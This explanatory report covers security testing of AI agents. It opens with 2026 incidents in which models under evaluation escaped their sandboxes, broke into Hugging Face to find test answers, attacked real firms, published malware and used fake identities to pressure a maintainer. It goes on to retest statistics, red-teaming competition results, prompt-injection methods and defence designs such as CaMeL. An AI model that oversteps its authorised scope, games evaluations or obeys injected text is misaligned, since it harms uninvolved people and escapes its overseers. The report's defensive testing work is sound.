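On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it five days earlier. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

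OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several failures behind the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its agents, but not in this evaluation. It estimates its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One team noticed an agent reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening, and the evaluations resumed.

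OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to stop its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and search 141,006 past runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins. In August, the company found a fourth that had happened in January. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. According to the prompts, Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

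In one case, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and it copied user data and deleted records. In another, it published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, where it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

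The September assessment also cast doubt on the most encouraging result from July. One model had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, and Anthropic had tentatively taken this as a sign that newer models behaved better. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. None had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since added such a test, so these incidents are a direct source of new test cases. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were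 simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the intended limits, in 10 of 122 runs. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

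Meta has also said that its models hacked real-world systems during testing before release, Axios notes.

All these models ran without some of their usual safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

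### Rules of engagement for an agent

A human penetration tester would have worked under tighter rules. CHECK, AWS and FedRAMP all expect testers to establish beforehand whose systems they may attack, and rules of engagement can also include conditions for stopping.

Much of this was missing in 2026. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases specified which systems were in scope. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible.

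Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Several resemble a penetration tester's rules:

- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no connection.
- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
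- Testers confirm beforehand that the task can be solved.
- A monitor watches each run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the agent leaves the agreed scope.

Australia published official guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026, less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. It is for organisations that test the hacking skills of AI models and agents or want to use them in cyber defence. It advises them to limit an agent's permissions, use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and test their emergency shutdown procedures. The guidance does not cover agents in everyday use, such as a company's recruiting agent.

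The Australian guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A client trusts a human tester's signature on the rules of engagement partly because the tester can lose their job or face prosecution for breaking them. An agent faces no such penalties, so it needs a network that physically or technically keeps it inside the test, as well as instructions. The people who run the agent have to accept the rules on its behalf and make sure it can't break them.

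The US government's work on its voluntary testing framework began before the July incidents. An executive order called for the framework on 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed it. The framework is for measuring whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Rules of engagement, by contrast, control what testers do while they measure. Testers also need such rules before they can start, because an attack without the owner's permission is normally a crime.

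### Did breaches create the earlier standards?

It is tempting to assume that an industry suffers a disaster and then writes a standard. The dates for web, mobile and cloud mostly run the other way:

| Field | Documents already public | Later incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | OWASP Top 10 (2003), OWASP checklist and first card standard (2004) | CardSystems (public in 2005), TJX, Heartland | Lost card business, fines and compulsory audits |
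| Mobile | OWASP's list of mobile risks (2011) | FTC cases over unchecked certificates (2014) | Compulsory assessments for two companies |
| Cloud | Cloud Security Alliance guidance (2009), FedRAMP (2011), CIS benchmark for AWS (2016) | Open buckets (from 2017), Capital One (2019) | A fine, safer defaults and new checks |
| Agents | OWASP's threat document (February 2025), Cloud Security Alliance test guide (May 2025) | EchoLeak (public in June 2025), Replit, Drift | Repairs by vendors and examples in OWASP's agent list |

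The intruder was already inside CardSystems when the card companies issued their standard in December 2004, but nobody outside the company knew. The famous breaches therefore can't have prompted these first documents. The breaches mainly gave card companies and regulators a reason to punish firms that had ignored known advice.

Breaches did change some documents later. After Capital One, CIS added a check for the older metadata service to its AWS benchmark. The payment card rules of 2013 required testers to check barriers like the one the Heartland intruders had crossed, although nearly five years had passed and the council may have had other reasons. The link is least clear for mobile. OWASP's verification standard and testing guide reached version 1.0 four years after the FTC acted, too long a gap to confidently credit the FTC.

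Public demonstrations better explain the first documents. Rain forest puppy had described breaking into a real site's forum three years before OWASP published its first Top 10. A demonstration shows practitioners what to test for, and they can write it down before anyone suffers a large loss. EchoLeak was also a demonstration. It showed that an attack could work against a widely used product, and its discoverers reported it before any criminal was known to have used it.

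OWASP published its first document on agent threats four months before EchoLeak became public, so its work on agents did not start with the incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite. They present OWASP's agent list as a response to EchoLeak, Replit and a case involving Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Those incidents gave the list concrete examples and may have shaped its wording.

No agent incident has yet driven security testing for agents the way the card breaches drove it for payments. EchoLeak had no known victims, Lemkin recovered the data, and Drift could be seen as an ordinary theft of credentials. The card breaches, by contrast, cost banks measurable sums of money, and the card companies could cut off a payment processor.

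The Hugging Face break-in has come closest to driving the testing of agents. It prompted new calls for curbs on AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), and led OpenAI to require monitoring for its most capable models. It also led to the search that uncovered Anthropic's cases. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with the new practices in place. It could insist on these practices because it controls access to those models, much as Visa controlled access to its card network. But its conditions apply to organisations that test how well a model can hack, so a shop can still deploy a refund agent without first having its security tested.

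## What does nondeterminism do to a test result?

In the invented test of the recruiting agent, the white text in the CV worked in two of five runs. Suppose the developers reword the agent's instructions, the tester submits the CV once more, and the agent ignores the hidden text. A web tester would record the flaw as repaired. But if the attack works on 40% of runs, an unchanged agent would pass the same retest 60% of the time.

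To plan a better retest, the tester needs to know why runs differ and how often the attack works.

### Four reasons why two runs differ

Much of the variation comes from the random choice of each next word. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely word. Testers can also repeat the same random draws by fixing the "seed", the number from which the software generates them. Where a provider offers these settings, they make a finding easier to reproduce, but the tester is then examining an agent with different settings from the one customers use. An attack that works on 5% of ordinary runs may never work at temperature zero.

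Some variation can remain even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of addition. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the agent writes afterwards may differ. Only the server's operator can make the software use a fixed order, which usually slows it somewhat. A company that rents its model from a provider normally can't control the rounding or log it.

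A change of context, unlike random draws and rounding, changes the agent's input. The agent may have read another email since the last run, stored a note about an earlier conversation or received a new date. A tester can remove this variation by restoring the agent's memory, files and mailbox before each run, much as Doupé, Cova and Vigna restored the server of their practice website. But results from a freshly restored agent may not hold for one with months of accumulated memory. The tester can also log everything the model receives, though the logs may contain private messages. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that the log of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, which are words and pieces of words.

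Finally, the system may change while its name stays the same. A provider may update the model, alter a default setting or add a filter without telling customers. Some providers let customers request a dated version of a model, which prevents some of these changes until the provider retires that version. Customers who stay on a dated version also miss any later improvement in the model's resistance to attack.

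A changed default can mislead professional testers too. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, had labelled some of its runs for Anthropic "without thinking", meaning that the model did not reason in writing before it acted, but a new default had switched the reasoning on. Anthropic disclosed the error in September 2026 in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model). Testers can reduce this risk by setting every option explicitly and checking in the output that each one took effect.

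### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds on one attempt. The attempt fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the next, all k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
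|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

An attack that works once in 100 attempts looks harmless in a short test, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed. The attacker can also spread those attempts across many agents. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises those inboxes. Each recipient gets only one message, so no recipient sees a suspicious series of failures.

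Testers have to make sure that the runs are independent, as the analysis assumes. An agent with a memory may treat the second copy of a CV differently because it remembers the first, and a mail filter may block a sender after ten messages. Restoring the agent before each run removes these effects. If the agent has a memory in real use, the tester should also run some attacks without restoring it and report those results separately.

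### How many clean runs does a retest need?

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n failures and no successes can work out the largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives this 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

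After 100 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate, p, is 3%. After 300, it is 1%, but an attack with a 1% success rate would still probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The tester needs 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.01%. The bound means that if p were higher, a clean series of that length would occur less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that p lies below it.

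If an attack succeeds on 5% of runs and a repair does nothing, a single retest, which is normal for a web flaw, will still pass 95% of the time. Fifty retests will all pass about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). The tester needs 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and 90 to bring it below 1%.

This calculation depends on the original success rate, which the tester may know only roughly. Two successes in five runs suggest a rate of 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 85%. An unrepaired agent would pass all five retest runs 8% of the time if the true rate were 40%, and 77% of the time if it were 5%. It is therefore worth measuring the rate more precisely before the repair. Otherwise, the tester should plan the retest for the low end of the interval.

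Testers also can't easily tell a complete repair from a partial one by retesting. If new instructions cut an attack's success rate from 40% to 1%, a series of 59 runs will be clean more than half the time. The result to report is "no success in 59 runs", which puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 5%. Comparing two imperfect versions takes even more runs. A developer who wants to know whether a new prompt has halved a 10% success rate needs about 435 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

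### What an average hides

The formula works for one attack on one task. People often apply it to an average over many tasks, where it can be badly wrong.

If the recruiting agent has ten tasks, and hidden text succeeds on 10% of attempts in one task and never in the other nine, the average success rate is 1%. Putting 1% into the formula gives an estimate that 100 attempts per task would break 63% of the tasks. But the attempts would almost certainly break only the weak task, which is 10% of the total. Using the average exaggerates how many tasks are at risk and hides that one of them is almost sure to fail.

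Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, attacks would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The lower actual rate at 100 attempts suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others.

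Anthropic now reports both the share of attack attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread randomly, they would have occurred in about 18 scenarios, but they occurred in seven. A developer would want to examine those seven first.

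An attack's success rate also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. When the Opus 4.6 system card came out in February 2026, other developers' cards did not report success by number of attempts, so buyers could not make the same comparison for those developers' models.

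### The same attack, 25 times

An experiment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes closest to measuring the effect of randomness alone. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. In each scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent encounters hidden instructions for a malicious task while working on it. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

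CAISI chose five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average across the tasks, 57% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 80% succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The size of the change varied widely by task.

A single-attempt test had therefore missed many attacks that the agent would sometimes carry out. But if every attack had a 57% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so this average also hid large differences between attacks. CAISI also warns that the average doesn't measure how much damage an attack could do. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program worked often and could give an attacker control of the computer, while the ransom task rarely worked but would do serious harm if it did.

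### 1.8 million attempts

Competitions produce far more data. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK's AISI invited the public to attack agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios with simulated tools, including one in which a medical assistant must not reveal another patient's records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

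The success rate depends on the denominator. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the organisers divided successes by user sessions, which gave an average of 12.7%. By that measure, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. OpenAI's o3 joined late, which the organisers caution may have inflated its rate, presumably because the attackers had already had weeks of practice.

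The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one query, the attacks got models to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. These attacks had already worked on an agent, so the results apply to a skilled attacker with a good collection of attacks.

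Randomness also doesn't explain the whole rise from one query to ten. The collection held more than 100 attacks per scenario, so ten queries could be ten different attacks. Even an agent that behaved identically on every run would fail more often as an attacker tried more wordings. CAISI repeated the same attacks, whereas success after ten queries in a collection like this one mostly depends on how many different attacks the attacker has.

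In a follow-up competition focused on indirect injection, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and again found at least one successful attack on each, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was seldom true.

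Because attacks can transfer from one model to another, there is less reason to judge an agent by the first few attacks attempted against it. An attacker can practise for weeks on another model or on a private copy of the same product, then send the victim one email. In the 2025 competition, a single template with a blank for the harmful task made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58% of the scenarios tested.

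### Attackers don't choose at random

The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on the success probability of the attack that the tester repeated. If the tester instead drew many attacks at random from a collection, the rule bounds the average success probability across that collection. An attacker has no reason to choose at random, and may pick an attack that works more often than the average.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word the hidden text in the CV, and one works 90% of the time while the others never work. The average success rate is 0.09%. A tester who tries 100 of the wordings has a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one and reporting a clean result. An attacker who keeps changing the wording in response to the agent's behaviour is searching for the dangerous one. Randomness has little to do with this, because a repeatable agent with one wording that always works would pass the same test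 about as often.

In CAISI's tests, the strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time against the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for that model using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack simulations, although they had been designed only for office tasks.

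Attackers also improve while the model stays the same. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its earlier attempts. Against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, one version succeeded on 2.68% of attempts across 40 coding scenarios. A stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 90.93% of attempts and in every scenario. Both tests were run without Anthropic's probes, which check tool results for injected instructions. With the probes on, the stronger version's success rate fell to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

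Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a forecast. Shade had trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may give them away. These are fair reasons not to read 90.93% as the risk to an ordinary customer, but 2.68% still isn't an upper limit, since only the attacker changed between the two results.

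The same caution applies to a result of zero. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, up to 2.3% of situations (3 divided by 129) could be vulnerable. Anthropic later reported no success against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts each and its strongest safeguards on. Ten attempts on one page reveal little about other pages, so the bound for new scenarios is 3 divided by 110, or 2.7%, rather than 3 divided by 1,100, which is below 0.3%. The 2.3% and 2.7% bounds cover only attacks like the ones in the test, which Anthropic had generated against an older model, Opus 4.7.

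### Which model answered?

When Fable 5.1's filters detect a request that may involve hacking, they can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. All of those successes came from the roughly 64% of requests that Opus 4.8 answered, not from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The filter decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. The test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled those, so we can't divide 3 by 2,826 and conclude that it almost never falls for an injection. In another Gray Swan test, which used attacks collected from competitions, the fallback made no noticeable difference.

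Other testers have handled this problem differently. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers in the score, while Vals AI published two scores, one including those answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. A company deploying an agent needs the combined score, since its customers will get answers from both models, but a developer repairing the agent needs a separate score for each model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic notifies users when a request goes to a weaker model, so testers can record which model answered each time.

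### Reporting a rate instead of a pass

A finding about an agent should include how often the attack worked. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also ask for the limits beyond which the attack fails. For the recruiting agent, the result might read: "The hidden text led to an invitation in 20 of 200 runs (10%, 95% interval 7% to 15%), with the memory restored before each run." The report would also list the model version, the settings, the exact CV and the safeguards that were on. A developer who tries the steps once and sees the attack fail would then know this is the usual outcome.

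A confidence interval can be too narrow if it treats repeated attempts in the same environment as independent. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic reports that 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with its improved safeguards on, and gives sample sizes of about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Treating those attempts as independent gives a margin of about half a percentage point. But the attacker made up to 100 attempts in each environment, so the attempts may have come from only a few dozen environments. To generalise to new environments, a tester should calculate the interval from the differences between environments, which will usually make it wider.

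Low rates are also sensitive to scoring mistakes. If an automated judge wrongly counts one failed attack in 100 as a success, an agent that resists every attack will appear to fail 1% of the time. In the 2025 competition, automated judges made the first decision, and human experts were available for appeals. The organisers applied a stricter automated judge before they reused the attacks. Checking the payment itself, as in the refund test, avoids many such mistakes.

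A company can't decide whether to use an agent from its failure rate alone, even if that rate is well measured. It might tolerate a 1% chance of a wrong ranking but not a 1% chance of emailing every applicant's address to a stranger. Huo and colleagues found no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Project teams set their own limits for acceptable failure, so two agents that both "passed" may have met very different requirements.

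### Rules that must hold on every run

Many agent tasks have no single correct output. Two summaries of the same CV can differ in every sentence and both be good, so a test that compares the output with an expected text would constantly raise false alarms. Software engineers deal with this through property-based testing, in which the tester writes a rule that every acceptable run must obey, generates many varied inputs and checks the rule on each run.

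For the shop's refund agent, the rule might be that no refund above $50 is issued without a manager's recorded approval. The test program would vary the amount, the language, the customer's story and the hidden text in an attached receipt, then check the payment after each run. The wording of the agent's reply would not affect the result, and even one forbidden payment in 10,000 runs would count as a finding.

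A related technique, metamorphic testing, compares two runs whose inputs differ in a way that shouldn't matter. The tester could submit a CV with and without the white text and check whether the applicant's rank changes. Since rank may vary a little by chance, the tester has to run both versions many times and compare the two sets of ranks.

These tests only catch breaches of rules that someone has written down. A refund agent could obey the $50 rule on every run and still reveal other customers' addresses. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered security, performance and similar requirements. They know of several tools that adapt property-based testing to agents, but no framework that handles nondeterminism across models, prompts, tools and memory together.

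Testers can observe only some runs, but the rule must hold on all of them. A thousand runs without a violation give an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate for inputs like those in the test, so the payment system still needs to enforce the limit.

### Logs that testers can replay

If an attack works once and then fails twenty times, the client may doubt that it ever worked. Testers can prove that it did with a full log of the run, which Huo and colleagues call a trajectory. It contains the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. It also helps testers find where the agent went wrong, because an agent that misreads an instruction in its second step may do nothing visibly wrong until its fortieth.

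Testers can use the log to replay a run by feeding the model's recorded outputs back into the surrounding software, which will then attempt the same actions each time. This works well for retesting a fix made outside the model. If the payment system now refuses the $200 refund that it made in the original run, it should refuse it on every replay. But the replay doesn't run the model, so it can't show whether new instructions have made the model more resistant to attack.

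Testers can learn that by restoring the agent to a point in the log and having the model generate many new continuations from there, as Anthropic did with the model that had stopped its attack on a real company.

Replay is still awkward in practice. Websites change between runs, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the tester has to simulate them. Huo and colleagues note that commercial monitoring products record trajectories in detail but are usually separate from developers' test suites. A developer may study a failure in the monitoring product and never turn it into a test.

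### Testing again after every change

A yearly test suits an agent even less than it suits a cloud system, because the provider may update the model, and the company may edit a prompt or connect a new tool, several times a month. OWASP designed its Agent Security Regression Harness for this situation. *The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) similarly proposes continuous independent testing for security products.

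Repeated runs make testing expensive. Suppose a company tests its agent against 40 known attacks after every change. To detect any attack that succeeds 5% of the time, with a 5% chance of missing each one, it must run each attack 59 times, or 2,360 runs in total. To detect attacks that succeed 1% of the time with the same confidence, it needs about 12,000 runs. It could do fewer runs of attacks that can do little damage.

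A changed prompt can trigger these tests automatically, but an unannounced update by the provider can't. To detect such updates, the company can run a small fixed set of attacks every day. If an attack that used to fail starts to succeed 3% of the time, 100 runs have about a 95% chance of revealing it. Smaller changes may go unnoticed for days. FedRAMP's regular checks of cloud settings are easier, because each check only has to read a setting once.

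Developers also need to stop rerunning failed tests until they pass. Many teams do this with conventional software because some tests are "flaky", meaning that they sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the program. But if an attack succeeds on 5% of runs, the next run will block it 95% of the time and the test will pass. A team that accepts that pass would discard nearly every such finding.

The age of the attacks also affects the result. A fixed set shows whether old weaknesses have returned, but attackers develop new methods. Gray Swan held its competition on indirect injection in late 2025 and repeatedly in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It updates its benchmark with the results, which makes the benchmark more realistic but the scores harder to compare. Anthropic first published an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for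 Opus 5, as The Decoder reported. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. By then it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and had tested the model with its filters and fallbacks on.

A company therefore needs two sets of attacks, one that it keeps unchanged to compare versions of its agent and one that it renews to test how well the current version resists current attackers. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test it includes. A company that switches to Opus 5.5 still has to repeat its own tests, because Anthropic's scenarios don't include the company's prompts, tools and permissions.

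## Can prompt injection be fixed as SQL injection was?

In December 2025, NCSC published an argument that developers may never be able to repair prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

### Why a parameterised query has no equivalent

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes for security professionals who treat the two flaws as variants of the same thing. The argument has five steps:

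1. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and many attacks on a computer's memory share a cause. A system takes data from an outsider and carries it out as an instruction.
2. In all these systems, data and instructions are different kinds of thing. A database engine carries out a command, but it only stores a value or uses it in a query.
3. Engineers can therefore enforce the difference. With a parameterised query, the engine can't treat the visitor's text as a command, whatever the text contains.
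4. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. The recruiter's instruction to score a CV and the applicant's hidden text are both part of that sequence.
5. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, mark the outside text, or scan it for attacks. All of these lay a distinction over a mechanism that doesn't contain one, so they make attacks less likely to work without ruling them out.

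The flaw may therefore never go away completely. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. Capital One, for instance, could have configured its firewall to refuse the intruder's request. But David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", which developers should expect to be fooled sometimes. Their job is to make this rarer and limit the damage.

This argument is about current language models. It doesn't rule out that training could make successful attacks extremely rare, or that someone will eventually build a model that takes in instructions and data through separate channels.

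Randomness plays no part in any of the five steps, so they apply equally to a model that behaves identically on every run.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes the same point mathematically. In Dongol's model of an agent, the attacker chooses which texts the agent treats as instructions and when it acts on them. Once those choices are made, the agent's behavior involves no randomness. In the simplest example, the agent looks up its user's account number, reads the attacker's email and then requests a web address containing the number, which leaks it on every run.

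### What a retest can close

Retests for SQL injection and prompt injection both try only a few inputs. With SQL injection, the tester can still close the finding because the repaired line of code contains a placeholder, which blocks the attack for every possible input. When a developer tries to fix prompt injection by rewording an agent's instructions or switching to a better-trained model, the tester has no such line to check and must rely on test runs, which cover only the attacks somebody thought to try.

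It helps to split the finding in two. The first finding, that the model acts on hidden text in a CV, stays open, with a dated measurement of how often this happens. The second, that hidden text in a CV can cause an invitation to be sent without a recruiter's approval, can be closed if the mail system now requires that approval.

No tester can confirm that an agent "is not vulnerable to prompt injection", so checklists should instead cover limits on its exposure that a tester can confirm, such as having no way to send email after reading outside text. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who explain how they reduce it.

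### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

A company can use a model that attackers can fool, as long as fooling it achieves nothing. David C accepts this and recommends using safeguards in conventional software to limit what the system can do. In an online discussion, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at the rule that while a model is processing somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't send mail from an employee's account, so an assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is reading the stranger's email.

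Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, had already worked out six designs on a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility:

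| Design | How it works | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Loses much of what a language model is good at |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | The text can still change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still falsify the answer about itself |
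| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads it and has no tools | The second model can still return text that the attacker wrote |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and, where needed, models without tools | As with a fixed plan, the text can still change the contents of an action |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer can't take account of the deleted details |

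"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests a map-reduce design for a recruiting agent. A separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and the agent ranks applicants on those fields. Hidden text in a CV can still inflate that applicant's record, as lying in visible text could, but it can't make the agent reject everybody else.

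### CaMeL: a program written before the post arrives

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It combines the dual LLM with a written program. Suppose a user asks the agent to tell the accounts department how much a supplier is owed. The first model, which sees only this request, might write:

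```python
letter = inbox.latest(sender="supplier")
total = reader("find the amount due", letter)
email.send("accounts@shop.example", total)
```

Here `reader` is the second model, which has no tools. Hidden text in the letter can make it return the wrong amount, but can't add a line to the program. CaMeL also labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Conventional software checks those labels against a policy before every action. The policy might, for example, forbid sending private data to an outsider.

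The protection assumes that the user's own request is honest. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, that somebody must write and maintain a policy for each tool, and that CaMeL's completion rate on the AgentDojo tests is 67%. They work for a security company and propose their own additions to the design.

Later estimates of the loss in usefulness vary widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it "comparatively modest". Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found a much larger loss. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs with each of two models. With the checks off, it completed about twice as many, but a few attacks succeeded. The rerun used only 16 different tasks, so it is weak evidence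 about other kinds of work. Even so, a buyer should ask whether a supplier measured usefulness and security with the same settings.

### What later work found

Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's labelling. In one, CaMeL marked a variable as secret only when the program changed it. If a secret determined whether the program skipped that change, the variable could reveal the secret without being marked. The other came from a loop that retried blocked programs, which let an attacker learn one bit from each block and recover the whole secret over many attempts. Both are conventional software bugs that a tester can reproduce and a developer can fix permanently.

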